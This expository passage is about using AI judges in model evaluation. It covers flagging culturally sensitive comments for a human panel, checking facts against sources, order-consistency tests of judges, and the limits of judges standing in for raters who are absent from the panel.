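AI judges can help a company decide which items need a varied human panel. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to distinguish D3's 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are sensitive, with recall, the share of sensitive comments that are flagged. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67 on this even mix, so the improvement was modest. The other model scored 0.71, which could be due to chance.

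A modestly accurate filter can still save a lot of work. Suppose the model caught 72 percent of the sensitive comments and wrongly flagged 28 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 comments, 100 of them sensitive, it would flag 324, including 72 of the sensitive ones. A random selection of 324 would include only about 32. The company would find more than twice as many sensitive comments by reviewing the same number, but the model would miss 28, so the company should also send the panel a random sample of the comments that weren't flagged.

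AI judges are also useful for checking facts, provided they look them up. Several judges working from memory can miss the same false claim, so *JuryProbe* (2026) checks the riskiest "accept" verdicts against sources. An AI judge with an up-to-date directory could check the crisis line in every reply for every country, which the five American raters could not do from their own knowledge.

AI judges can also help find inconsistent human ratings, such as very different scores for two nearly identical answers. Evaluators should test the judges for consistency too. When Han and Kim showed judges each pair of answers in both orders, the judges gave the same verdict both times in only 79 to 89 percent of cases. A consistent judge can still be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time it repeated a comparison, but its agreement with users (kappa) was only 0.30.

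The case for AI judges is much weaker when they stand in for users who aren't on the panel. *AltRA-Test* (2026) argues that replacing human annotators is useful only if the replacement preserves the signal they share. A company that validates its judge against American raters can show at best that the judge preserves the signal those raters share. Showing even that requires care, because evaluators usually validate judges with percent agreement, which Norman and colleagues say overstates how well the judges discriminate. A company with no Polish raters can have a model check whether a crisis number works in Poland, but it needs to ask people there whether the reply sounds caring. Until it does, it should report that the evaluation leaves out Polish users.
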